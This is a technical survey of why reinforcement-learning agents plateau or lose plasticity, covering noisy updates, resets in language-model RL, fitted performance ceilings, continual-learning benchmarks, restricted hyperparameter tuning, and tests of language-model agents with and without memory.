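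Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that more environments also put more kinds of puzzle in each batch, which could help for reasons unrelated to noise. Noisy descent does not fully explain the original agent's decline either. With a constant step size and constant noise, the distance in the toy problem levels off and does not get worse. Something must therefore have changed during training, possibly the rising curvature that Grieco and colleagues describe.

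The evidence comes mainly from one family of physics tasks with frequent rewards, where small changes in policy tend to make small changes in return, as gradient descent needs. On a task that rewards only a rare success, an agent could get stuck for lack of exploration, and even a million copies of a policy that never succeeds would all get zero reward. Beukman and colleagues also chose Kinetix partly because earlier agents were far from the best possible score, which left more room to improve than many benchmarks do.

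### Language models: resets and the two stages of training

The same question about plateaus arises in reinforcement learning on language models. Here the amount of training usually means the number of updates or GPU-hours, because generating answers takes most of the computation.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The problems covered maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and a program could check the answers. The researchers used GRPO and worried most that the model's answers would become too similar, leaving GRPO with nothing to compare. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choices more random, only delayed this.

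A penalty for moving away from a reference model helped keep the answers varied, but as the model moved further away, the penalty increasingly dominated training and held back progress. NVIDIA therefore replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and cleared the optimiser's running averages whenever validation scores fell or stopped rising, dividing training into successive stages.

- The first stage ended in instability and falling scores. After a reset, scores rose again in the second stage with otherwise unchanged settings.
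- Gains levelled off again around the fifth stage. The next two stages doubled the number of answers per problem from 16 to 32 and included two more resets, and scores improved.

The second stage gives the clearest evidence for resets, although a reset changes both the reference and the optimiser. In the later stages, the number of answers per problem also changed. More answers make the comparison less noisy, so the gains in those stages are also consistent with Beukman and colleagues' explanation. The final model beat its starting point by 14.7 per cent on maths, 13.9 per cent on programming and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. Those figures may be somewhat optimistic, because NVIDIA took some of its validation problems from the final evaluation benchmarks and used the validation scores to decide when to intervene.

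Studies of shorter training had reached a gloomier conclusion, which was that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do but narrows the range of problems it can solve in many attempts. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both findings can be right at different points in training. They analyse a model choosing a single word. The network gives each word a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. Leaving out the learning rate, the expected change in a word's score simplifies to

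change = probability of the word × (its advantage − the average advantage)

Suppose a good word has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5, the best word has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, and a useless word with a reward of 0 has the remaining probability. The average reward is 0.401. The good word's score rises by 0.5 × 0.399, or 0.20, and the best word's by only 0.0006. The best word's probability falls at first because the good word's share grows.

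Once the model almost always writes the good word, the average reward nearly equals that word's reward, and the word's score stops rising. The best word can then become more likely each time the model writes it, but this is rare, so performance may stay flat for a long time, much as in Kakade and Langford's two-state example, where the agent improved too slowly to notice. The analysis covers only one-word answers and leaves out PPO-style limits on updates. It shows how a plateau could end, but not when, or whether a real run would last long enough.

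### Estimating the ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to predict where a run would level off before it got there. They fitted this curve to a model's score after C GPU-hours:

score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is. The test problems were 1,000 chosen at random from a set of about 53,000 maths problems and held out of training, so they were new to the model but of the same kind as the training problems. Every 100 updates, the model was scored on 16 answers to each test problem.

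In the longest run, a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 7,400 updates, which took 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours stayed close to the scores from the second half. The estimated ceiling was 0.645, or 64.5 per cent of answers correct. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings within about 0.015 of one another.

Changes that sped up early learning often left the ceiling unchanged, and some changes that raised the ceiling slowed early learning. With 768 answers per update, the estimated ceiling was 0.610, and the model was halfway there after about 2,500 GPU-hours. With 2,048, the ceiling was 0.645, but the model took about 10,900 GPU-hours to get halfway. Based on the fitted curves, the model with the smaller batch would have made 93 per cent of its total gain after 10,000 GPU-hours, and the one with the larger batch only 46 per cent.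 Beukman and colleagues cite this as a sign that their findings may extend to language models.

Rounding differences could also cause an early plateau. In one version of the training method, calculating the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because small rounding differences between the program that generates answers and the one that updates the model had been distorting the updates. With the final combination of methods, the same fix made little difference to this model.

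The forecast depends on the form of the curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for language-model training, to the same data between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0. Leaving out the data before 5,000 hours changed the prediction to 0.74. Their chosen curve gave 0.645 with either data range. That curve also can't predict a collapse. A standard GRPO method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more of its answers exceeded the length limit, and its scores no longer matched the forecast.

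Whether models kept improving also depended on the test. Models trained with smaller batches stopped improving early on separate competition problems, even while their scores on the 1,000 held-out problems kept rising, so looking at only one test would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

### Early gains that don't last

Three studies continued training models after the models had reached their best scores. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, trained a small model to suggest ideas to a larger one with fixed weights, and rewarded the small model according to how often the larger one then solved the problem. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images, and compared a reward for the final answer alone with a finer one based on a list of criteria. *Autorubric*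 (2026) includes a small experiment that also used written criteria as the reward.

| Study | Length | Problems used for scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labiad and colleagues | 750 and 900 updates, for two versions of the reward | 1,000 hard maths problems held out from training | Steep rise for about 200 updates, then flat; one version collapsed near update 750 |
| Yu and colleagues | 1,000 updates, with a checkpoint every 100 | 15 public benchmarks, also used to choose the best checkpoint | With the final-answer reward, early gains on many benchmarks, then a plateau or decline; longer-lasting gains with the finer reward |
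| *Autorubric* | 49 updates, with a test every 5 | 81 prompts, also used to choose the best checkpoint | Peak of 0.795 at update 25, then a fall to 0.629 at update 45 |

Labiad and colleagues planned 200 updates, then extended the runs to check whether they had stopped too soon. At 200 updates, the larger model solved 38.6 per cent of the problems within 128 attempts with one version of the reward and 35.3 per cent with the other. The two versions were level by about 300 updates, and neither rose clearly above 40 per cent afterwards. The larger model had failed every attempt at these problems when the researchers selected them, so many of the unsolved 60 per cent may be beyond its ability. The flat curve could therefore reflect the fixed model's limits rather than a failure of learning.

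The version that was ahead at 200 updates was the one that collapsed, with its score falling to about 28 per cent and only partly recovering. Around that time, up to 60 per cent of the small model's outputs hit the length limit before they were complete, similar to the warning sign that Khatri and colleagues found.

The declines in the other two studies are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues report the best of ten checkpoints, chosen by its average over the same 15 benchmarks, so their headline scores leave out the later decline, which appears in separate plots. In *Autorubric*, the peak is the highest of ten noisy tests on 81 prompts, so part of it is probably luck. But the score on the training prompts also fell, from 0.825 on the third pass over the data to 0.698 on the fifth, which makes a real decline more likely.

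### How to test for a plateau

The simplest test is to keep training. Labiad and colleagues trained for about four times their original budget and found that they had already achieved nearly all the available gain by their planned stopping point. They also found an instability they would otherwise have missed. An extension can still be too short. Extending the original Kinetix agent's training from five billion steps to ten billion, for example, would have revealed little about what a different set-up could do with a trillion.

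A fitted ceiling helps to estimate how much a longer run would gain. According to the curve for Khatri and colleagues' larger batch, the model had made about 97.7 per cent of its total gain after 100,000 GPU-hours, and another 100,000 would bring that to 99.3 per cent. But the estimated ceiling applies only to that model and training method. The same researchers estimated a higher ceiling, 0.710, for a larger model, so the smaller model's plateau was not the limit of the task. In Kinetix, the maximum achievable score is uncertain because the random generator produces some unsolvable puzzles.

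Experimenters can identify the cause of a plateau by training several copies of the agent from the same checkpoint, changing one factor in some and leaving the others as controls. If copies with smaller policy changes or larger batches start improving again, the updates were probably too large given the noise in the gradient estimates. If a fresh network learns well from the agent's stored experience while the old network doesn't, the old one has probably lost plasticity. If neither helps but more varied actions do, the agent wasn't exploring enough.

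The control matters because restarting can itself change training. NVIDIA's resets, for example, cleared the optimiser's running averages. The copies also need to run long enough to show whether the improvement lasts. In the toy problem, cutting the step size on the plateau brings rapid progress for about 100 updates, and then the distance levels off again at 0.15.

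## Experiments with changing tasks and restricted tuning

On an unchanging task, an agent that has nothing left to learn and an agent that can no longer learn both produce a flat learning curve. Changing the task reveals the difference. Suppose two robot vacuums each collect 60 grams per trip, the most their apartment allows. The owner then moves all the furniture, and both drop to 25 grams. Over the next week, one climbs back to 60, while the other stays near 25 because it can no longer learn.

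If neither vacuum had recovered, the new layout might have been harder. The experiment therefore needs a control, such as a third vacuum that starts in the rearranged flat with a fresh network. If the control reaches 60 and a trained vacuum doesn't, the trained vacuum's history is the cause.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used this control with an image classifier. They trained a network to recognise five kinds of object, then added five more at a time until there were 100. Accuracy falls as the number of kinds grows, even for a newly trained network, so at each stage they trained a fresh network on the same images for comparison. The old network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 kinds. With all 100, it was 5 per cent less accurate than the fresh one.

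The old network had lost plasticity. This differs from forgetting, where an agent gets worse at an old task while it learns a new one. An agent can forget everything and still learn each new task as quickly as a beginner, or remember its first task perfectly and learn nothing afterwards.

### Forgetting and transfer in COOM

*COOM* (Tomilin, Fang and colleagues, 2023) measures forgetting and the speed of new learning on a benchmark based on the shooting game Doom. An agent sees the game in first person and plays a fixed sequence of tasks, with 200,000 steps on each. One kind of sequence changes only the look of the game, such as the wall textures and the enemies. Another also changes the goal, so an agent that has learned to hunt enemies may next have to hide from them.

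Every 1,000 steps, the experimenters test the agent on all the tasks in the sequence. They convert each score to a *success* value, where 0 is random play and 1 is the score of an SAC agent that trained on that task alone until it stopped improving. They then calculate two quantities:

forgetting = success on a task when training on it ends − success on it at the end of the sequence

forward transfer = (AUC − AUC of a fresh agent) / (1 − AUC of a fresh agent)

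Here AUC is the agent's average success while it trains on a task. Forgetting is an average over all tasks except the last, and forward transfer is an average over all except the first.

An agent might learn two tasks in sequence, hunting and then hiding. Its success at hunting is 0.8 when it finishes practicing that task and 0.3 after it has learned to hide, so its forgetting is 0.5. Its success at hiding averages 0.6 during learning, compared with 0.5 for a fresh agent. Its forward transfer is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which means that its experience of hunting closed a fifth of the gap between the fresh agent and a perfect score.

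The division makes forward transfer sensitive to the fresh agent's score. If the fresh agent averaged 0.8 and the experienced one 0.7, forward transfer would be −0.5, although their scores again differ by only 0.1.

The table gives results for four methods on the eight-task sequence with changing goals, averaged over ten runs. All four build on SAC.

| Method | What it does about earlier tasks | Average success | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
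|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Nothing; it just keeps training | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| EWC | Penalises changes to weights that mattered for them | 0.65 | 0.05 | −0.38 |
| PackNet | Freezes the weights that matter most for them | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| ClonEx-SAC | Stores some of their data and trains the agent to keep acting as it did then | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

Fine-tuning learns new tasks faster than a fresh agent but loses about half of what it gained on old ones. EWC keeps nearly all of its gains on old tasks but learns new ones much more slowly than a fresh agent. Tomilin and colleagues weakened the penalties in EWC-type methods, which increased forgetting without noticeably improving learning on new tasks.

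The average success figures probably describe the end of the sequence, although the paper's formula averages over all of it, including the time before the agent has met a task. Under that formula, even an agent that mastered each task instantly and never forgot would average only about 0.56, because agents in this sequence do poorly on a task before they train on it.

These experiments are easier than learning in a world that changes without warning, because the agent always knows which task it is playing and its network has a separate output layer for each task. All the methods did worse with a single shared output layer. On a harder version of the eight tasks, the best method reached an average success of only 0.20.

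### Atari games in rotation

Psychologists described loss of plasticity in neural networks around 2000. It drew little attention in reinforcement learning until about 2021, when researchers began reporting related problems under several names. One was *primacy bias*, an agent's tendency to fit its early experience so closely that it learns badly from later experience.

In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a strong agent would lose plasticity if its task kept changing. They trained Rainbow on five Atari games in rotation, with 20 million frames (5 million steps) per visit, and kept its network and stored experience from one game to the next. Some experiments ran for 2 billion frames and took 50 days.

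Their baseline was a hypothetical *reset agent* that starts from scratch at every switch. It forgets everything but always learns as well as a new agent, so an agent that does worse must have lost some ability to learn. Rather than run the reset agent, they recorded a fresh Rainbow agent's learning curve on its first visit to each game and repeated that curve for every later visit.

Rainbow played fairly well on its first visit to each game. In most games its performance then dropped sharply, and it learned more slowly on each return until it showed no sign of improving. DQN deteriorated in the same way when it rotated through ten games. Each curve averages only five runs, and Abbas and colleagues say their results show how such agents can fail, not that they always will.

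The amount of change had a less predictable effect. When the agent rotated through ten versions of Breakout, it again lost plasticity, especially in the versions that added new ways to control the ball. In Freeway, it recovered faster each time it returned to a version and beat its earlier scores. In Space Invaders, it kept playing well in all but one version.

By the tenth visit to Alien, Rainbow's weights changed only 20 per cent as much as on the first visit. An agent that played only Alien for the same number of frames still changed its weights 75 per cent as much. Rainbow's prediction errors had grown, so it had plenty to correct, but its gradients had shrunk almost to zero.

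The cause was dead neurons. Rainbow's network uses the common ReLU function, which passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero. When a neuron outputs zero, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so gradient descent can't revive it unless its inputs change. Eventually less than 1 per cent of the neurons in the network's last hidden layers were active.

Abbas and colleagues replaced ReLU with *CReLU*, which outputs both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). For an input of −2, ReLU gives 0 and CReLU gives 0 and 2, so one output of each pair is active unless the input is zero. With CReLU, Rainbow matched or beat the reset agent every time it returned to any of the five games. CReLU made little difference when the agent learned each game separately, so its advantage in the rotation seems to come from preserved plasticity.

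With CReLU, the agent still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it. An ordinary Rainbow agent that played a single game without interruption for the same total time did much better in three of the five games, and its lead grew with each visit. In Atlantis and Boxing, one visit was enough to learn to play well.

Tomilin and colleagues later repeated the rotation on COOM and found no loss of plasticity. Their SAC agent went through four tasks ten times, with 100,000 steps on each task per round, and reached about the same success each time. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Atari result, because the algorithms and games differ, and all ten rounds in COOM add up to 4 million steps, which is less than one visit to one Atari game.

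### An ant on changing ground

Dohare and colleagues tested PPO on the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for moving forward efficiently. They changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps, so it had to adjust its gait. They averaged results over 100 runs, far more than most experiments of this kind. An earlier version of their work, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), included only a preliminary experiment with reinforcement learning.

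PPO did well for the first 2 million steps, until the friction first changed, and then kept getting worse. Changing the settings of its optimiser, Adam, helped, but performance still declined after the first two friction changes. The performance of two other versions of PPO dropped briefly after each change and then recovered. One used *L2 regularisation*, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at every update, and the other used a new algorithm called continual backpropagation along with a little L2 regularisation.

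They then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. PPO's average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. An experiment that ended at 3 million steps would have shown only the rise.

In these runs most of PPO's neurons became inactive and its weights kept growing. L2 regularisation stopped the growth, but it made the weights so small that the ant couldn't commit to a good way of walking. Continual backpropagation did better overall on this task.

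**How continual backpropagation works.** The algorithm is ordinary gradient descent, except that it also replaces a few little-used neurons with new random ones as training goes on. It does this in four steps:

1. After each update, it gives every neuron a usefulness score, which is a running average of the size of the neuron's output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. A neuron with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights that add up to 2 scores 1, and a dead neuron scores 0.
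2. It picks the least useful neurons for replacement at a very low rate. With a rate of 1 in 100,000 per update, a layer of 1,000 neurons loses one every 100 updates.
3. It gives each chosen neuron new random incoming weights, drawn as they were at the start of training, and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new neuron therefore doesn't affect the network's output until training finds a use for it.
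4. It protects the new neuron from replacement for a fixed number of updates, because a neuron with outgoing weights of zero would otherwise score 0 and go straight back into the queue.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't enough for lasting learning and that a network also needs a source of randomness. Their evidence shows that randomness helps, but not that it is essential. L2 regularisation adds no randomness, yet it largely preserved plasticity in the ant experiment with changing friction. It also kept a network improving over at least 5,000 image-classification tasks, while networks with standard training had fallen to about the level of a linear model by the 2,000th task. CReLU adds no randomness either. Continual backpropagation also needed some L2 regularisation on the ant, because without it the method's results depended heavily on its settings.

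### Resets, penalties and normalisation since 2025

Dead neurons, large weights and low feature rank often accompany loss of plasticity, but Maheshwari and colleagues cite work showing that each of these links can disappear or reverse in constructed cases. *SingularClip* (2026) lists several newer explanations, including that training traps the weights in regions that are hard to leave. Because researchers have not agreed on a cause, they mostly judge remedies by how well the agents perform.

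**Resets.** The simplest remedy is to periodically replace the whole network with a fresh one and let it relearn from stored experience. A fresh network acts badly until it has relearned, so performance drops suddenly after every reset. These drops do little harm in a simulator, but a robot vacuum that resets near the top of the stairs could fall and break.

Maheshwari and colleagues measured these drops on four simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of 1 million steps per task. Performance collapsed with ordinary resets at one update per step. RDE keeps several networks and resets one at a time, but its performance still dropped sharply because a newly reset network could choose actions. Maheshwari and colleagues' method, AltNet, avoided the drops by training a reset network on the other network's experience before letting it act. The table shows the average AUC over the four tasks.

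| Updates per step | SAC without resets | Ordinary resets | RDE | AltNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 430 | 467 | 510 | 543 |
| 4 | 409 | 565 | 585 | 617 |

Ordinary resets had a higher average AUC than no resets even at one update per step, where their performance collapsed. These tasks never change, so the results also don't show how AltNet would perform on a new task.

**Penalties on the weights.** Regenerative regularisation works like L2 regularisation but pulls the weights towards their initial random values, from which the network could learn easily. Parseval regularisation keeps each layer's weight matrix close to orthogonal, so that the layer neither stretches nor flattens the signals that pass through it. According to *SingularClip*, researchers applied Parseval regularisation to continual learning in 2024, and in 2026 others replaced the penalty with a periodic step that makes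 the matrices orthogonal directly.

Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to keep them in a steady range. In Dohare and colleagues' experiments, normalisation made loss of plasticity worse, as did Adam and dropout, two other popular tools. But normalisation is often useful in reinforcement learning. *SingularClip* cites a 2025 explanation for this, which is that normalisation makes the training objective better conditioned, meaning that the objective's curvature is more even across directions.

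Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, combined normalisation with resets. They trained SAC on three simulated control tasks and added measured amounts of noise to the agent's observations and actions. Resets with layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise, so two remedies that help separately may not work better together.

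Remedies for plasticity loss helped on the two harder tasks, and they helped more as the observations got noisier. Noise sped up plasticity loss on hard tasks but could help the network stay plastic on easier ones. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training. In the most difficult noisy settings, however, the main problem was instability in the agent's value estimates, which restoring plasticity would not fix by itself.

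### Tuning over the whole lifetime

All these comparisons depend on how the designers chose the hyperparameters. They usually try many settings for the full length of the experiment, then report the best setting's results over the same length. In Atari, for instance, a designer might test each setting for 200 million frames and report the best setting's scores at 200 million frames.

Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, argue that tuning an agent over its whole lifetime defeats the purpose of experiments on continual learning. An agent that learns forever should cope with changes its designer didn't foresee, but a designer who tunes this way has already seen every change many times.

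Tuning can replace much of the adapting an agent would otherwise have to do itself. DQN has more than 14 hyperparameters, and depending on their values it can learn very slowly and steadily or fast enough to track each change. Choosing the values after seeing the agent's whole lifetime amounts to choosing the algorithm that suits that particular sequence of events. Mesbahi and colleagues found that all the algorithms they tested succeeded equally with lifetime tuning, so they couldn't tell from this experiment which ones suit continual learning.

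Their alternative is the *k-percent rule*. If the experiment lasts n steps, the designer may try each setting for only the first k per cent of them:

tuning steps per trial = 0.01 × k × n, rounded down

The designer then fixes the best setting and runs the agent for all n steps. With 10 million steps and a k of 1, each trial lasts 100,000 steps. The rule imitates real projects, such as building a controller for a water-treatment plant, where engineers can experiment for a limited time before the system has to run on its own.

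### What short tuning does to DQN and SAC

Mesbahi and colleagues tested the rule on four problems.

- **Non-stationary Catch.** The agent moves a paddle at the bottom of a small board to catch falling objects. Every 10,000 steps the environment swaps two entries in what the agent observes. The experiment lasts 10 million steps, and each tuning trial covers the first 100,000, which include ten of the roughly 1,000 swaps.
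- **Continuing cart-pole.** The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. If the pole falls, the environment stands it up again and the run continues. The rules never change. The lengths are the same as for Catch.
- **Jelly Bean World.** The agent explores a two-dimensional grid and learns which objects to collect and which to avoid, and the rewards for them change during the run. The experiment lasts 1.5 million steps, and tuning covers the first 300,000, or 20 per cent.
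- **Quadruped.** A simulated four-legged robot learns to walk and then has to run. The designer tunes SAC only on the start of the walking task.

In Catch and cart-pole, DQN tuned on the first 1 per cent of its lifetime learned quickly but then deteriorated, while DQN tuned over its whole lifetime maintained its performance. Choosing the settings by AUC, by performance in the last 10 per cent of the tuning period or by the worst run did not prevent the collapse. The collapse in cart-pole is the most informative result, because the task never changed. DQN also did poorly in Jelly Bean World with 20 per cent tuning.

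The selected settings help explain these results. In Catch, all three selection methods chose a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the default of 0.0001. In Jelly Bean World, DQN's tuned learning rate was again 0.001 instead of 0.0001. Short tuning also favoured less exploration. In cart-pole, it selected a random-action rate of 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for lifetime tuning.

Short trials favor settings that learn quickly. Suppose a learning rate of 0.001 reaches a catch rate of 0.9 within 50,000 steps, but performance starts to decay after a million. A rate of 0.0001 reaches 0.9 only after 500,000 steps and then stays there. A designer who sees 100,000 steps will choose 0.001, whichever selection method they use. Short trials can also undervalue random actions, which reduce reward immediately but may help only after a later change. The mismatch between short trials and long runs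 is a more severe form of the problem of transferring hyperparameters between short and long Atari budgets, because here the designer can never retune.

SAC's settings shifted in a similar way. Tuning on the start of the walking task led to a learning rate of 0.001 instead of the usual 0.0003, and a replay buffer of 10,000 steps instead of 1 million. A buffer of that size holds half the data from a trial of about 20,000 steps, but only a tiny share of the data from the full run.

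### Which fixes held up

Mesbahi and colleagues then modified DQN and SAC with remedies for plasticity loss and tuned them under the same restrictions. One remedy, PT-DQN, splits the value estimate between two networks. A temporary network learns quickly and is reset at intervals, and a permanent one slowly absorbs what the temporary one has learned.

| Remedy | Catch, 1% tuning | Cart-pole, 1% tuning | Jelly Bean World, 20% tuning | Quadruped, 1% tuning |
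|---|---|---|---|---|
| CReLU | Good | Good only when the worst run decided the settings | Good start, then collapse after the third change | Best single remedy |
| Layer normalisation | Failed with two of the three selection methods | Consistently good | Failed, at times worse than plain DQN | Not reported |
| L2 regularisation | Good | Softened the collapse, then declined steadily | Helped | Less effective than CReLU |
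| Pull towards initial weights | Good | Softened the collapse, then declined steadily | Best | Made SAC worse |
| PT-DQN | Good | Steady with two of the three selection methods | Helped | Does not apply to SAC |

Most remedies improved on the plain agent, so restricted tuning revealed differences that lifetime tuning had hidden. But no remedy worked well on every problem. Pulling the weights towards their initial values worked best in Jelly Bean World but was harmful on the robot. Judged only by early performance, layer normalisation had the opposite effect to CReLU in both cart-pole and Jelly Bean World. PT-DQN was perhaps the most dependable remedy for DQN, though it was not always the best.

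The ranking also depends on k. In Jelly Bean World, CReLU did badly with 1 per cent tuning and improved as the tuning period grew, while layer normalisation started fairly well but was the worst remedy at 20 per cent. Reporting results for only one value of k could therefore mislead readers, just as reporting only one training budget could.

The k-percent rule limits the length of each trial but not the number of trials. For Catch, Mesbahi and colleagues list values for seven hyperparameters, which give 960 combinations. If they tried every combination with ten runs each, tuning took 960 million steps, or 96 times the agent's lifetime. No operator of a water-treatment plant could do that. They intend the rule as a test that favours robust algorithms, not as a way to tune real systems. The rule serves that purpose, but an agent that passes the test may still need far more tuning than a real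 project allows.

### AgarCL

Most experiments switch between tasks at fixed moments, but the real world often changes gradually, and partly because of what the agent does. *The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgarCL to study this kind of change. It is based on the online game Agar.io, in which each player controls a cell in a shared arena. A cell grows by eating food pellets and smaller cells, and larger cells can eat it. The reward is the change in the cell's mass.

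The game changes as the agent succeeds. A cell's speed is 100 / mass^0.439, so a new cell with a mass of 25 moves at about 24 units and one with a mass of 1,000 at about 5. The view zooms out as the cell grows. Each cell also loses 0.2 per cent of its mass per second, which is almost nothing for the small cell but two pellets' worth for the large one. If another player eats the agent, the agent restarts at a mass of 25, but the arena doesn't reset and that player keeps the extra mass.

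Mohamed and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC for 160 million frames, with ten runs each. None learned to play the full game effectively. An agent that never stops has no natural tuning period, so the researchers used settings they had tuned separately, on much shorter runs of a simpler game of collecting pellets. Some of the failure may come from those settings.

To check that AgarCL rewards continued learning, the researchers needed a version that at least one agent could play. They added about twice as many pellets and made them reappear five times as often, and PPO then learned a reasonable policy. They froze copies of the policy after 32 million and 48 million steps and let them keep playing. The frozen copies did well at first, but their performance eventually collapsed.

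With four computer-controlled opponents instead of eight, PPO learned a fairly stable policy, and freezing it did no such harm. Whether an agent needs to keep learning can therefore depend on a single environment setting.

In the easier game, ordinary PPO's performance began to fall before 100 million frames. The researchers added three remedies to it: continual backpropagation; ReDo, which resets inactive neurons; and Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all weights and adds small random changes. None of these versions showed the decline, and they tended to score higher on average, although the runs varied a lot. But none played well, and there was little sign of learning on the full game. The researchers used standard settings for the remedies, so tuning might improve them somewhat.

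The researchers suspect that the main obstacles are exploration and working out which earlier actions led to a reward. A set of smaller games supports this. With pellets laid out along a square path, no loss of mass and regular restarts, DQN, PPO and SAC all played about as well as a person. Without the restarts, all three failed on the path. An agent that strayed and lost sight of the pellets had trouble finding them again, and no new episode returned it to the start.

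## Tests of language-model agents with and without their past experience

Agents such as DQN and PPO learn by changing their weights. Most language-model agents can't do this after deployment because their developers have fixed the weights, although a few products keep retraining. A language-model agent consists of a model and a *harness*, the software that feeds text to the model, carries out its actions and keeps its files. The agent can still improve with fixed weights if the harness passes information from one job to the next.

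The simplest way for an agent to use past experience is through its *context*, the text that the model reads before each response. The harness can leave the record of earlier jobs there, or the agent can write notes to a file and read them later. Suppose an agent spends 20 steps on Monday finding out which command runs a project's tests. If it writes the command down, it needs fewer steps for a repair on Tuesday, even though its weights haven't changed.

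The model reads about what happened earlier, and it may or may not act differently. This isn't reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because no algorithm shifts the policy towards higher reward the way GRPO does when it trains a language model's weights. The measurement problem is the same, though: an experimenter still has to find out how much of the agent's performance comes from its experience.

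Ordinary benchmarks can't show whether an agent improves with experience, because their problems are independent and the agent starts each one afresh. The order of the problems makes no difference to the expected score, which reflects what the agent could do before the test began. Memory benchmarks usually test whether an agent can recall facts from an old conversation. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues for judging memory by whether it improves later actions. Stored information can fail to help because the agent lost it, couldn't find it, didn't use it, or used it to no benefit, and a recall test covers only the first two. The paper proposes running the same agent with its accumulated memory and again with the memory reset.

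### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without their past experience on six sequences of 12 to 120 related problems. Depending on the sequence, the agent answers questions about a database, repairs two open-source programs, plays poker, forecasts furniture sales, tracks radio transmitters, or estimates survival from studies of a fictional disease.

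A sequence of problems must meet three criteria. The agent's general knowledge from training must leave it room to improve at the start. The problems must share a hidden structure that the agent can reuse. And the environment must give feedback, such as error messages or test failures, that lets the agent work out this structure. A sequence drawn from an existing benchmark would usually fail the second criterion, because designers make those problems as varied as they can.

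In the database sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. A correct answer earns

reward = 1 − (exploratory queries used / 15)

and a wrong answer earns 0. The designers gave the tables and columns obscure names and made the data inconsistent. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else, for example. An agent that has learned which table holds the electronics reviews, and which column marks verified purchases, can count the verified purchases with one query and earn 0.93. An agent that has to rediscover both facts might need three queries and earn 0.80.

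After question 20, the designers migrate the database. They move electronics prices to a new column but leave the old column in place with outdated prices. A query based on old notes therefore still runs and returns a plausible but wrong answer, so the agent has to notice that part of what it learned is no longer true.

### Gain and normalised gain

A rising reward could mean that the agent is learning or that the later questions are easier. A high reward could simply come from a strong model. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system a second time without access to its history and compare the two runs problem by problem:

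gain = reward with past experience − reward on the same problem without it

An easy question raises both rewards, so its easiness largely cancels out. To compare sequences with different scoring scales, they divide by the headroom that the memoryless run left:

normalised gain = (average reward with experience − average reward without) / (highest possible reward − average reward without)

Normalised gain is the improvement from experience divided by the largest improvement possible. If the highest possible reward is 1, a system that scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, a normalised gain of 25 per cent. A system that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 has a larger raw gain, 0.20, but a normalised gain of only 22 per cent, because it could have gained 0.90. On the database sequence, the coding agent Claude Code averaged 0.55 with its history and 0.21 without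 it, a normalised gain of 44 per cent.

### Plain context against memory systems

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and harness, running nearly all of them five times on each sequence. The simplest harness keeps the whole history in the context. Notepad has the model maintain its own notes, Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE keeps a playbook that it updates after every problem. The table shows seven of the combinations, averaged over the six sequences. Normalised reward is scaled so that 0 is GPT-5.4 without memory and 100 is the highest possible reward.

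| Harness | Model | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.30 |
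| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.80 |

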